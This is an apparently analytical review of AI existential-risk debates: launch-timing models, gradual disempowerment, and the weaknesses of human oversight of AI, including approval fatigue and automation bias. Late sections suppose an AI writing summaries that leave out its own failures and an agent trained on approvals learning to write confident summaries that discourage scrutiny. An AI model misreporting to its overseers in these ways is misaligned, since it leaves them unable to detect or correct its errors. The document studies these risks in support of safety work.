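Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Opponents often compare it to Russian roulette, where anyone who doesn't play is safe.

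His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

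which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, life expectancy after a successful launch would be 60 years, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Were those 60 years also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%.

These thresholds don't mean that people should launch at a 97% risk if they could lower the risk by waiting. When Bostrom adds safety progress, his formula turns out to be very similar to Binder's. Let *a* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *b* the rate afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07%). People should launch when the risk falls to

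(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *r*).

With the same 20% starting risk and 10% rate of safety progress, people who count only those now alive should launch after less than four months, at a risk of about 19%. Binder's formula gives a wait of 30 years. Nearly all of that difference comes from replacing a 0.1% yearly chance that everyone dies with a 2.5% yearly chance that any given person dies. For someone who counts only existing people, old age is already a catastrophe, whereas for a longtermist it threatens one generation out of possibly very many.

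Bostrom tests several refinements of his model. Valuing later years less than earlier ones tends to favor a later launch, because it makes a very long life worth less, but a large enough improvement in the quality of life reverses this. People may also value their first extra decade more than their hundredth, which makes them more cautious. Few, for example, would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. In most of these versions, the best delay is still under ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is fairly slow.

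Bostrom then allows for safety research to speed up once developers can study the actual system rather than weaker predecessors. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These assumptions often favour a pause of months or a few years between building the system and releasing it widely, and can even favour building it sooner so that researchers can begin the most productive work.

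Bostrom's advice resembles Carlsmith's preference for a delay in the "sweet spot", before AI can overpower people, but it is riskier. Bostrom's pause could come when a fully capable system already exists, so developers would have to keep it contained while they study it. They would also have to be willing to hold back an enormously valuable product that is ready to release, though Bostrom himself says any developer's lead over its competitors is only a few months.

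He warns that attempts to arrange a pause could backfire, for instance by moving development into military programmes or by turning a short moratorium into a permanent ban. For reasons like these, he says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

### Whose wishes the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, finds that disclaimer inadequate. He thinks it lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then say that he was only exploring one moral view. He also complains that the calculation measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. An average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would probably think the question absurd. They would be unlikely to answer 95%, or even 1%.

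Bostrom might reply that people haven't thought carefully about it. Häggström considers this an especially dangerous kind of paternalism. He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, since waiting for everyone to agree would amount to a ban. His demand resembles Ord's, and it would give people a form of control that Bostrom's models leave out.

When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, readers made the related argument that existing people care about their grandchildren and about humanity's survival, so a calculation on their behalf shouldn't treat extinction as no worse than everyone dying separately. Bostrom does consider concern for family members, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, because the young want their grandparents to live just as the old want their grandchildren to. That answer covers relatives who are already alive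 but not descendants who might never be born.

One reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, that would extend the best wait before launch from under four months to more than ten years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 7%. Even slight concern for the distant future would therefore change the best launch date greatly.

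Other readers questioned the assumption that a successful launch benefits everyone. A ruler who controlled an aligned superintelligence could keep the treatments for supporters or force everyone else into servitude. Life expectancy would then be a poor measure of success, and some outcomes might be worse than death. The objection seems especially strong because Bostrom's thresholds depend on multiplying a small chance of survival by the value of an extremely good life for every survivor.

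People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if anti-ageing medicine arrived first, people could reasonably wait much longer before launching superintelligence. If age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, even a 50-year wait might make sense. Critics replied that he models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. That estimate matters a great deal, since ordinary AI is already helping to design drugs.

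In the discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that governments already act more as if existing citizens matter than as if all possible future people do. That is probably true of most government budgets, but it doesn't follow that citizens would want their governments to accept a 19% risk of human extinction.

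### Growth, longer lives and the value of being rich

Economists have asked how much existential risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In the 2023 working-paper version of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. Jones calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what follows from different assumptions.

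In Jones's first model, people should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so he sets the starting value at 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should stop when the value reaches 10.

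How long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, which economists represent with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. When gamma is 2, extra money loses its appeal much faster, so at the same yearly risk they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all in either case.

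Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-off risk at launch, which is closer to how Binder and Bostrom think about it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about the benefits.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

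When gamma is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, because people can enjoy only so much wealth. Halving the death rate can justify a much larger risk because, as Jones observes, deaths avoided and deaths caused by extinction are "in the same units". This helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds, which rest on extra years of life, are so high.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving later generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when gamma is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%. This can happen because longer lives increase the population. If the same number of people were born every year, doubling everyone's lifespan would permanently double the population,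 so someone who adds up the well-being of all future people would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that gain.

This is compatible with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* because the two arguments concern different choices. Jones's longtermists must take AI's benefits now or lose them forever, while Bostrom's could wait until the technology is safer and still enjoy its benefits for nearly the whole of the future. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until its risk can't be reduced any further, and that calculations like his would apply only then.

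Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing. A coding error in the original version produced wrong results for the best length of pause. With the code corrected in August 2025, pausing is best under some assumptions.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of the population. Both give each person the same chance of dying, but only extinction prevents later generations from existing. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse and might therefore want stricter limits.

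### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether slowing technology reduces risk. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage when it can engineer dangerous viruses but can't yet defend against them, and the risk during this stage is 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. If technology stopped advancing halfway through the stage, the yearly risk would continue indefinitely.

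This reasoning requires that a safer stage lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and speed can't make it more likely. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people usually assert with little argument that humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the danger to be temporary. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk may first rise with new technology and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich.

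In the main simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, giving humanity a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the 16-point loss from launching too early in Binder's model.

The result also applies least clearly to superintelligence. It comes from an analysis of state risks, which people reduce by leaving the dangerous stage sooner. When developing a technology is itself dangerous, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speeding it up may raise, lower or not change the total risk. For example, if each experiment carries a fixed 1% risk, 20 experiments carry a total risk of about 18% whether scientists do them in two years or in twenty. Doing them faster would raise the total risk if it left people less time to learn from each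 one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond sensibly. A race to build superintelligence speeds up one technology much more than others, so the danger could arrive sooner without the protection. They say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their simulated world safer. A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against pausing superintelligence.

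### The numbers nobody can measure

Actuaries can measure death rates, and economists can estimate what people will pay to avoid dangerous jobs. The inputs that matter most to a longtermist are much harder to estimate. The background risk *d* rests on judgements such as Ord's, and there are no past launches of superintelligence from which to estimate *p*. The fraction *m* is harder still, because people disagree about how much control they would lose and how bad losing it would be. The answer also depends on value judgements that can't be measured, such as whether future generations count.

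The rate of safety progress, *r*, may be the most troublesome input for anyone planning a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan models a company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, below a fixed ceiling and finish development no more than a year late. Many of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed.

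Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about three months, for a total of about 17 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the permitted delay extends that to 30. The company therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30). Even at 57%, safety research would use all the computing power for the full 30 months, leaving none for building the AI.

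Gan proposes that the company do safety research before developing its models. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that started development a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest to keep improving safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. A regulator would have to choose the ceiling and the deadline before knowing whether safety research was productive enough for the plan to work.

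A slower pace can increase the danger from AI itself, because a company that spends longer at each level of capability also spends longer running models that might already be unsafe. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), whether the benefit of extra research time outweighs this danger depends on how productive safety research is and how risk changes with capability. These are factual questions, so two governments that both wanted to save as many lives as possible could still reasonably disagree about a pause.

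One response is for developers to commit to a rule for using new evidence to decide when to launch, rather than to a fixed date. Bostrom models this by supposing that developers start out not knowing which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, is their system's risk. They test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, they launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures.

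Such tests would catch a terrible system more reliably than a moderately dangerous one. If the risk were the same in every test, a system with an 80% chance of killing everyone would pass five tests about once in 3,000 attempts. One with a 20% chance would pass all five about a third of the time, and one with a 10% chance 59% of the time. Passing all five would therefore do little to show whether the risk was 10% or 20%, and both are far above the 1% at which humanity should launch in Binder's model. Bostrom adds that even good tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

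## How could relying on AI weaken people's power to decide?

People could lose the power to stop a launch even if no AI seizes that power. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there. It could happen while people are waiting for safer AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue most fully, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that relying on AI could weaken people's power to decide. They think this loss of power could end in an existential catastrophe even if engineers learned to make each AI system do what its designers intended.

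### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways: through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and through the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
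4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so people who lose their hold on one will find it harder to keep their hold on the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may become unable to command resources or affect what happens. That would be an existential catastrophe.

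The second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit control is important. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately use votes and purchases to get what they want. Implicit control comes from being needed. For example, a government that wants to crush a protest needs police officers willing to do it, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces waiting nearby did not attack them, partly because local officials were unwilling to order it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because no society has ever had to do without it.

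The claim that institutions serve people fairly well is open to dispute. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded in 2014 that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Later researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans want the same thing on about nine questions in ten, so ordinary people often get their way even if their opinions don't decide the outcome. If institutions already serve people badly, AI can do less damage, and part of the problem long predates AI. But people would also be less able to notice the drift and organise against it. The argument requires only that institutions serve people to some degree and could come to serve them much less.

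### From a cheaper rival to a state that doesn't need its citizens

Suppose two insurance companies use AI to assess claims. At one, an employee reviews every decision, which takes a day. The other lets the AI pay or refuse claims within seconds and charges customers less. The first company's managers may value human review, but if enough customers leave, they will have to drop it or close. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, expects public institutions to behave similarly. Once officials see human judgement as an "expensive bottleneck", removing it looks like good management, so it can happen without anyone intending harm.

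As companies buy AI instead of hiring people, wages become a smaller part of national income. The figures below are illustrative and assume a 30% tax on all income.

| | Today | After AI replaces most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 |
| Wages | 60 | 25 |
| Profits and rents | 40 | 475 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 150 |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

In the second column, the government is five times richer than today, while workers together earn less than half as much. A general strike today would cost the state most of its revenue, because companies can't make much profit without their staff. In the second column, it would cost about a twentieth. Schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves, so the state would lose its financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. It may still do so because officials are decent or voters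 insist.

The companies that supply most of the revenue gain more influence over the law, and may use it to win lower taxes or permission to automate more of the civil service. Explicit control then weakens too. Citizens still vote, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, and AI drafts and interprets them. The government also has less to fear from losing people's consent when it no longer needs them as clerks, soldiers or taxpayers. It can also use AI to watch people and influence what they believe, which makes organised resistance harder.

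No country has stopped needing its people entirely, so the nearest evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue. Political scientists have long argued that oil money weakens democracy because rulers don't have to bargain with people they don't need to tax, though they disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and stayed democratic, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, so it is only a partial test of what happens when a state can do without its people.

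### Richer but less powerful

People could lose power while getting richer. Suppose the world economy grows tenfold and people control a fifth of it. They would have twice as much as before, but they would be relatively disempowered, because someone or something else would decide what most of the factories, laboratories and armies do. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. If demand from the rest of the economy then tripled the prices of land, energy and food, people with doubled incomes could buy a third less of them than today.

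The most detailed critical reply, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The critic argues that people still receive the profits. AI systems don't own property, so the 475 units in the table go to human shareholders and landlords, and humanity's share of income hasn't fallen. Even if the law let AI earn wages, companies could make copies so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. A government could also tax AI wages at more than half and give the money to people.

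On this view, power would become extremely concentrated, but some people would keep it. The critic guesses that a future in which engineers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That seems a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is less comforting to someone who owns no shares and whose work nobody needs, because that person has lost most implicit control in either case. People in that position can still vote, and a majority could vote to tax the owners and share out the proceeds. The disagreement is partly about how long voting stays effective when voters can no longer strike, refuse to serve or withhold their taxes.

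The critic also builds a stronger version of the argument. In it, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Their AI doesn't seek power but is somewhat misaligned, so it spends some resources on aims of no value to anyone. People who let it act freely do best commercially. They come to believe that letting AI follow its own preferences is fine, and they buy models that play down the danger. More cautious people use AI less and fall behind.

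Compound growth makes even a small disadvantage serious. If cautious people begin with half of all wealth and earn 5% a year while the others earn 8%, their share falls to about 20% after 50 years, even though nobody has taken anything from them and they are more than 11 times as rich as when they started. A rule that bound both groups could stop this decline, but they would have to agree on it while the cautious group still has enough influence to demand it.

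### Why a loyal AI may not be enough

Suppose every person and company had an AI that served them faithfully. The manager of the slower insurance company asks for advice, and the AI recommends ending human review because that is the best way to save the business. If every other manager also follows equally good advice, together they may produce an economy that none of them would have chosen, just as two AI companies can race even when both would prefer to slow down. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Wiblin that ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you.

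An AI that serves one person can also directly reduce another person's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations of an assistant helping its user in a small grid world shared with a bystander. When a capable assistant that could intervene directly inferred the user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost power in 96% of the layouts. When the assistant instead tried to increase the user's own power to act, the bystander lost power in 27%. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Grid worlds are far too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts, but the assistant reduced bystanders' power without being hostile to them, and how often it did so depended heavily on how "helping" was defined.

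However, loyal AI could warn people that they were losing power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. Truthful, superintelligent advisers would warn them before they lost power. They would have every reason to prevent this, and they should be able to reach an agreement because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. The paper adds that a gradual loss of power gives everyone time to study the problem and respond as it develops.

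This objection applies most strongly to the people at the top, who have the means to act and the most to lose. For everyone else, a warning may not be enough. Governments have had authoritative reports on climate change for decades and have still done less than the reports recommend. Citizens might also get AI's help too late, because an AI clever enough to outmanoeuvre a government on their behalf could probably also replace most of them at work. And a government could refuse to let the public have an AI capable of organising a mass movement against it.

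Another proposed remedy is corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that a strong form of corrigibility would solve this problem. Another thought that even complete technical success would leave people without a plan for using it. Corrigibility would help people keep control over each system. But even if the insurance company's AI were perfectly correctable, pressure from competitors could still keep its managers from correcting it.

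Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to slow the process but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### How losing influence could lead to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that the result could include human extinction. They reason that the disempowerment would be global and permanent, and that people need a substantial part of the world's resources to live well. People need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, while data centres need electricity and cooling. An economy that people no longer controlled might take over land they depended on, much as farmers have cleared forests without hating the animals in them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI controlled most resources.

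Culture might make things worse. A society whose beliefs led its members to starve or stop having children used to run out of workers and soldiers, so such beliefs tended to die out. If machines did the work and the fighting, the society could carry on and its beliefs could spread. The critic on the Alignment Forum, who rejects much of the argument, accepts this point. But people would still choose which films, religions and political movements to support, and most people strongly want to stay alive. As long as people had money, companies would have a reason to give them culture that suited them.

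The weakest part of the argument is the step from lost influence to extinction. For extinction to follow, people would have to lose their property and legal rights as well as their share of the economy, and keeping eight billion people alive might cost a vastly richer economy very little. But low cost wouldn't guarantee survival, since humans have let many species die out that they could have saved cheaply. Even if people survived, they could end up in an inescapable dystopia, which Ord also counts as an existential catastrophe.

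### Would it matter if the AI always chose well?

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects a disaster even if AI acts in humanity's best interests. As AI becomes better than people at making decisions, anyone who insists on choosing for themselves accepts a worse result. People therefore hand over more choices, get less practice and become worse at choosing, which gives them more reason to hand over the rest. He expects professional skills, critical thinking and caring for others to fade. He also expects institutions to begin resisting human decisions because AI decisions are faster and more reliable.

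Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run the affairs of someone it judges unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, while still performing around the world, and told a judge she wanted her life back. Krook thinks a superhuman AI could put all of humanity in that position for people's own good.

Krook considers the objection that delegating to AI is often an improvement. In one comparison based on insurance data, Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. He responds with the example of a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The example works because the car shouldn't make that decision for you, even if it is right about the danger.

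Krook's conclusion depends on his assumption that nothing could compensate for a loss of autonomy, which is too strong for most delegation. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut gives up one choice but may live years longer and make many others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about skills in *Who's in Charge?*. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go wherever they like with a satellite receiver. They consider the loss of a skill disempowering when people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement.

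A conservatorship also differs from ordinary delegation because the person under it can't choose to end it. This suggests that whether people can still tell when the AI is serving them badly, and take the decision back, is a better test than how many decisions they hand over. Krook's spiral threatens both abilities, and evidence that people lose skills they stop practising makes it more plausible. But the spiral isn't inevitable. Someone who delegates the household accounts to have more time for local politics may gain influence, and some writers think that even a large, deliberate handover to aligned AI could be wise.

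### Catastrophe by accumulation

Many accounts of AI risk describe a single turning point, such as a superintelligence escaping control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers can get into essential networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because nobody trusts what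 they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Accumulated damage can make collapse more likely even if disasters become no more frequent and none is worse than those the world has already survived. If the world suffers one severe shock a year and has a 99.9% chance of recovering from each, the chance of an unrecoverable collapse over 50 years is about 5%. If accumulated damage reduces the chance of recovery to 98%, the chance of collapse rises to 64%.

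Kasirzadeh describes a world that breaks down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues most fear one that might run very efficiently for purposes that have little to do with people. The two processes could reinforce each other, since a public that has lost influence will find it harder to make governments repair fragile systems.

Critics may object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the chance to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the way Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Most of those economies recovered within a few years, so Covid is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly but much weaker evidence that it can become permanent.

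Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both theories include many processes that make matters worse and hardly any that push back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect, as when customers ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. The belief that AI will soon make workers unnecessary could therefore cause a political upheaval well before it comes true. That upheaval might halt the slide, or it might be dangerous in itself.

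This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, and the 2026 campaigns to slow AI development are an early sign of opposition. But part of the argument for gradual disempowerment is that opposition weakens over time. Strikes work while employers need workers, and tax revolts work while the state needs people's taxes. People therefore have their best chance of resisting early, when the harm is still hard to see. This weakens the case for waiting to deal with disempowerment as it appears.

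### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Most of this debate is theoretical, but Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in how people use AI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the secret services are following them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every romantic message for a user to copy.

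The sample contained 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, so the rates below are rough.

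Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential for borrowed value judgements and for actions against the user's values was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The danger was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

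Users had apparently already adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message that Claude wrote. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. The approval rate was below average when users had acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

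This matters because companies train AI on people's preferences, which could make models more flattering and more willing to make decisions for users. But when Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will like, to choose among responses to 360 artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering responses didn't change much. Training on preferences may therefore leave the problem in place without making it much worse. Some users may also want to defer. A grieving person who asks for help with a funeral speech, and is glad to have it, hasn't necessarily lost anything.

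During 2025, potentially harmful conversations became more common among those that users rated, particularly from about June. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. The models may also have made fewer basic mistakes for users to report, which would raise the share of potentially harmful conversations among those rated.

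These figures don't measure how much control a society has over its institutions. The researchers studied separate conversations with one company's chatbot, and they couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next or observe what happened to wages, taxes or laws. The two kinds of disempowerment can also occur separately. A state could stop needing its citizens' taxes even if they all held accurate beliefs and wrote their own love letters. Thousands of people could also follow a chatbot's advice about their marriages without weakening parliament.

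Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link. Before AI competes with people on its own, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If those who use AI produce more but let its judgements replace their own, work that reflects nobody's values could gradually displace work that reflects someone's. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to follow organisations for several years and record who makes each important decision and whether anyone there could still reverse it.

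## Does human oversight of AI work in practice?

Organisations usually try to keep control of AI by appointing people to oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A person overseeing AI may be an approver, a monitor or a reviewer. The AI can't act until an approver says yes. A monitor watches the AI at work and can interrupt it. A reviewer sets the AI's aims, leaves it to work and examines the results. Approvers and monitors mostly control single decisions, while a reviewer may have more control over the system. All three jobs get harder as AI becomes faster and does more.

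People who oversee AI run out of attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. People who supervise AI agents get a stream of requests for permission and often stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

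People monitoring an automated system can run out of time to correct it. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The software was far simpler than a modern AI agent, but the staff who were at their desks and able to intervene didn't understand the fault, and one attempted repair made it worse. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

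Reviewers can miss rare errors or find them too late. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a week, five of them disastrous, and a reviewer checks a random 100. The sample has about a 5% chance of including any of the five. The reviewer could read a summary of all 10,000 instead, but if the AI writes the summary, it may leave out its own failures.

Reviewing many cases together can also reveal problems that are hard to notice one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the program had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

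### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over from a failing machine requires more skill than running a working one, but the operator now gets less practice and knows less about what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge added that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which hardly anything happens.

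As a machine becomes more reliable, its operators get less practice at handling failures. If it fails every week, they get about 50 chances a year to practise, but if it fails once in ten years, many of them will never have handled a failure before they have to deal with one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct because it passes the tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

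Training might make this worse. Suppose a company counts every approval as a success and trains its agent to get more of them. Tired overseers are more likely to approve a short, confident summary than one that raises awkward questions, so the agent learns to write short, confident ones. Overseers then have even less reason to look closely. Sharma and colleagues found that users often rate potentially disempowering conversations highly, which makes this more plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole cycle as a risk and have not measured it.

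They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. That is a good answer about workload, but it doesn't settle how much skill people lose or whether they get it back. Much of the evidence on agents so far also consists of programmers' own accounts.

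### When the machine is wrong

Psychologists have better evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

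Real systems make far fewer mistakes than that, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often radiologists are misled at work. But it does suggest that expertise only partly protects people from being misled. An AI can also mislead overseers by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had failed to flag them.

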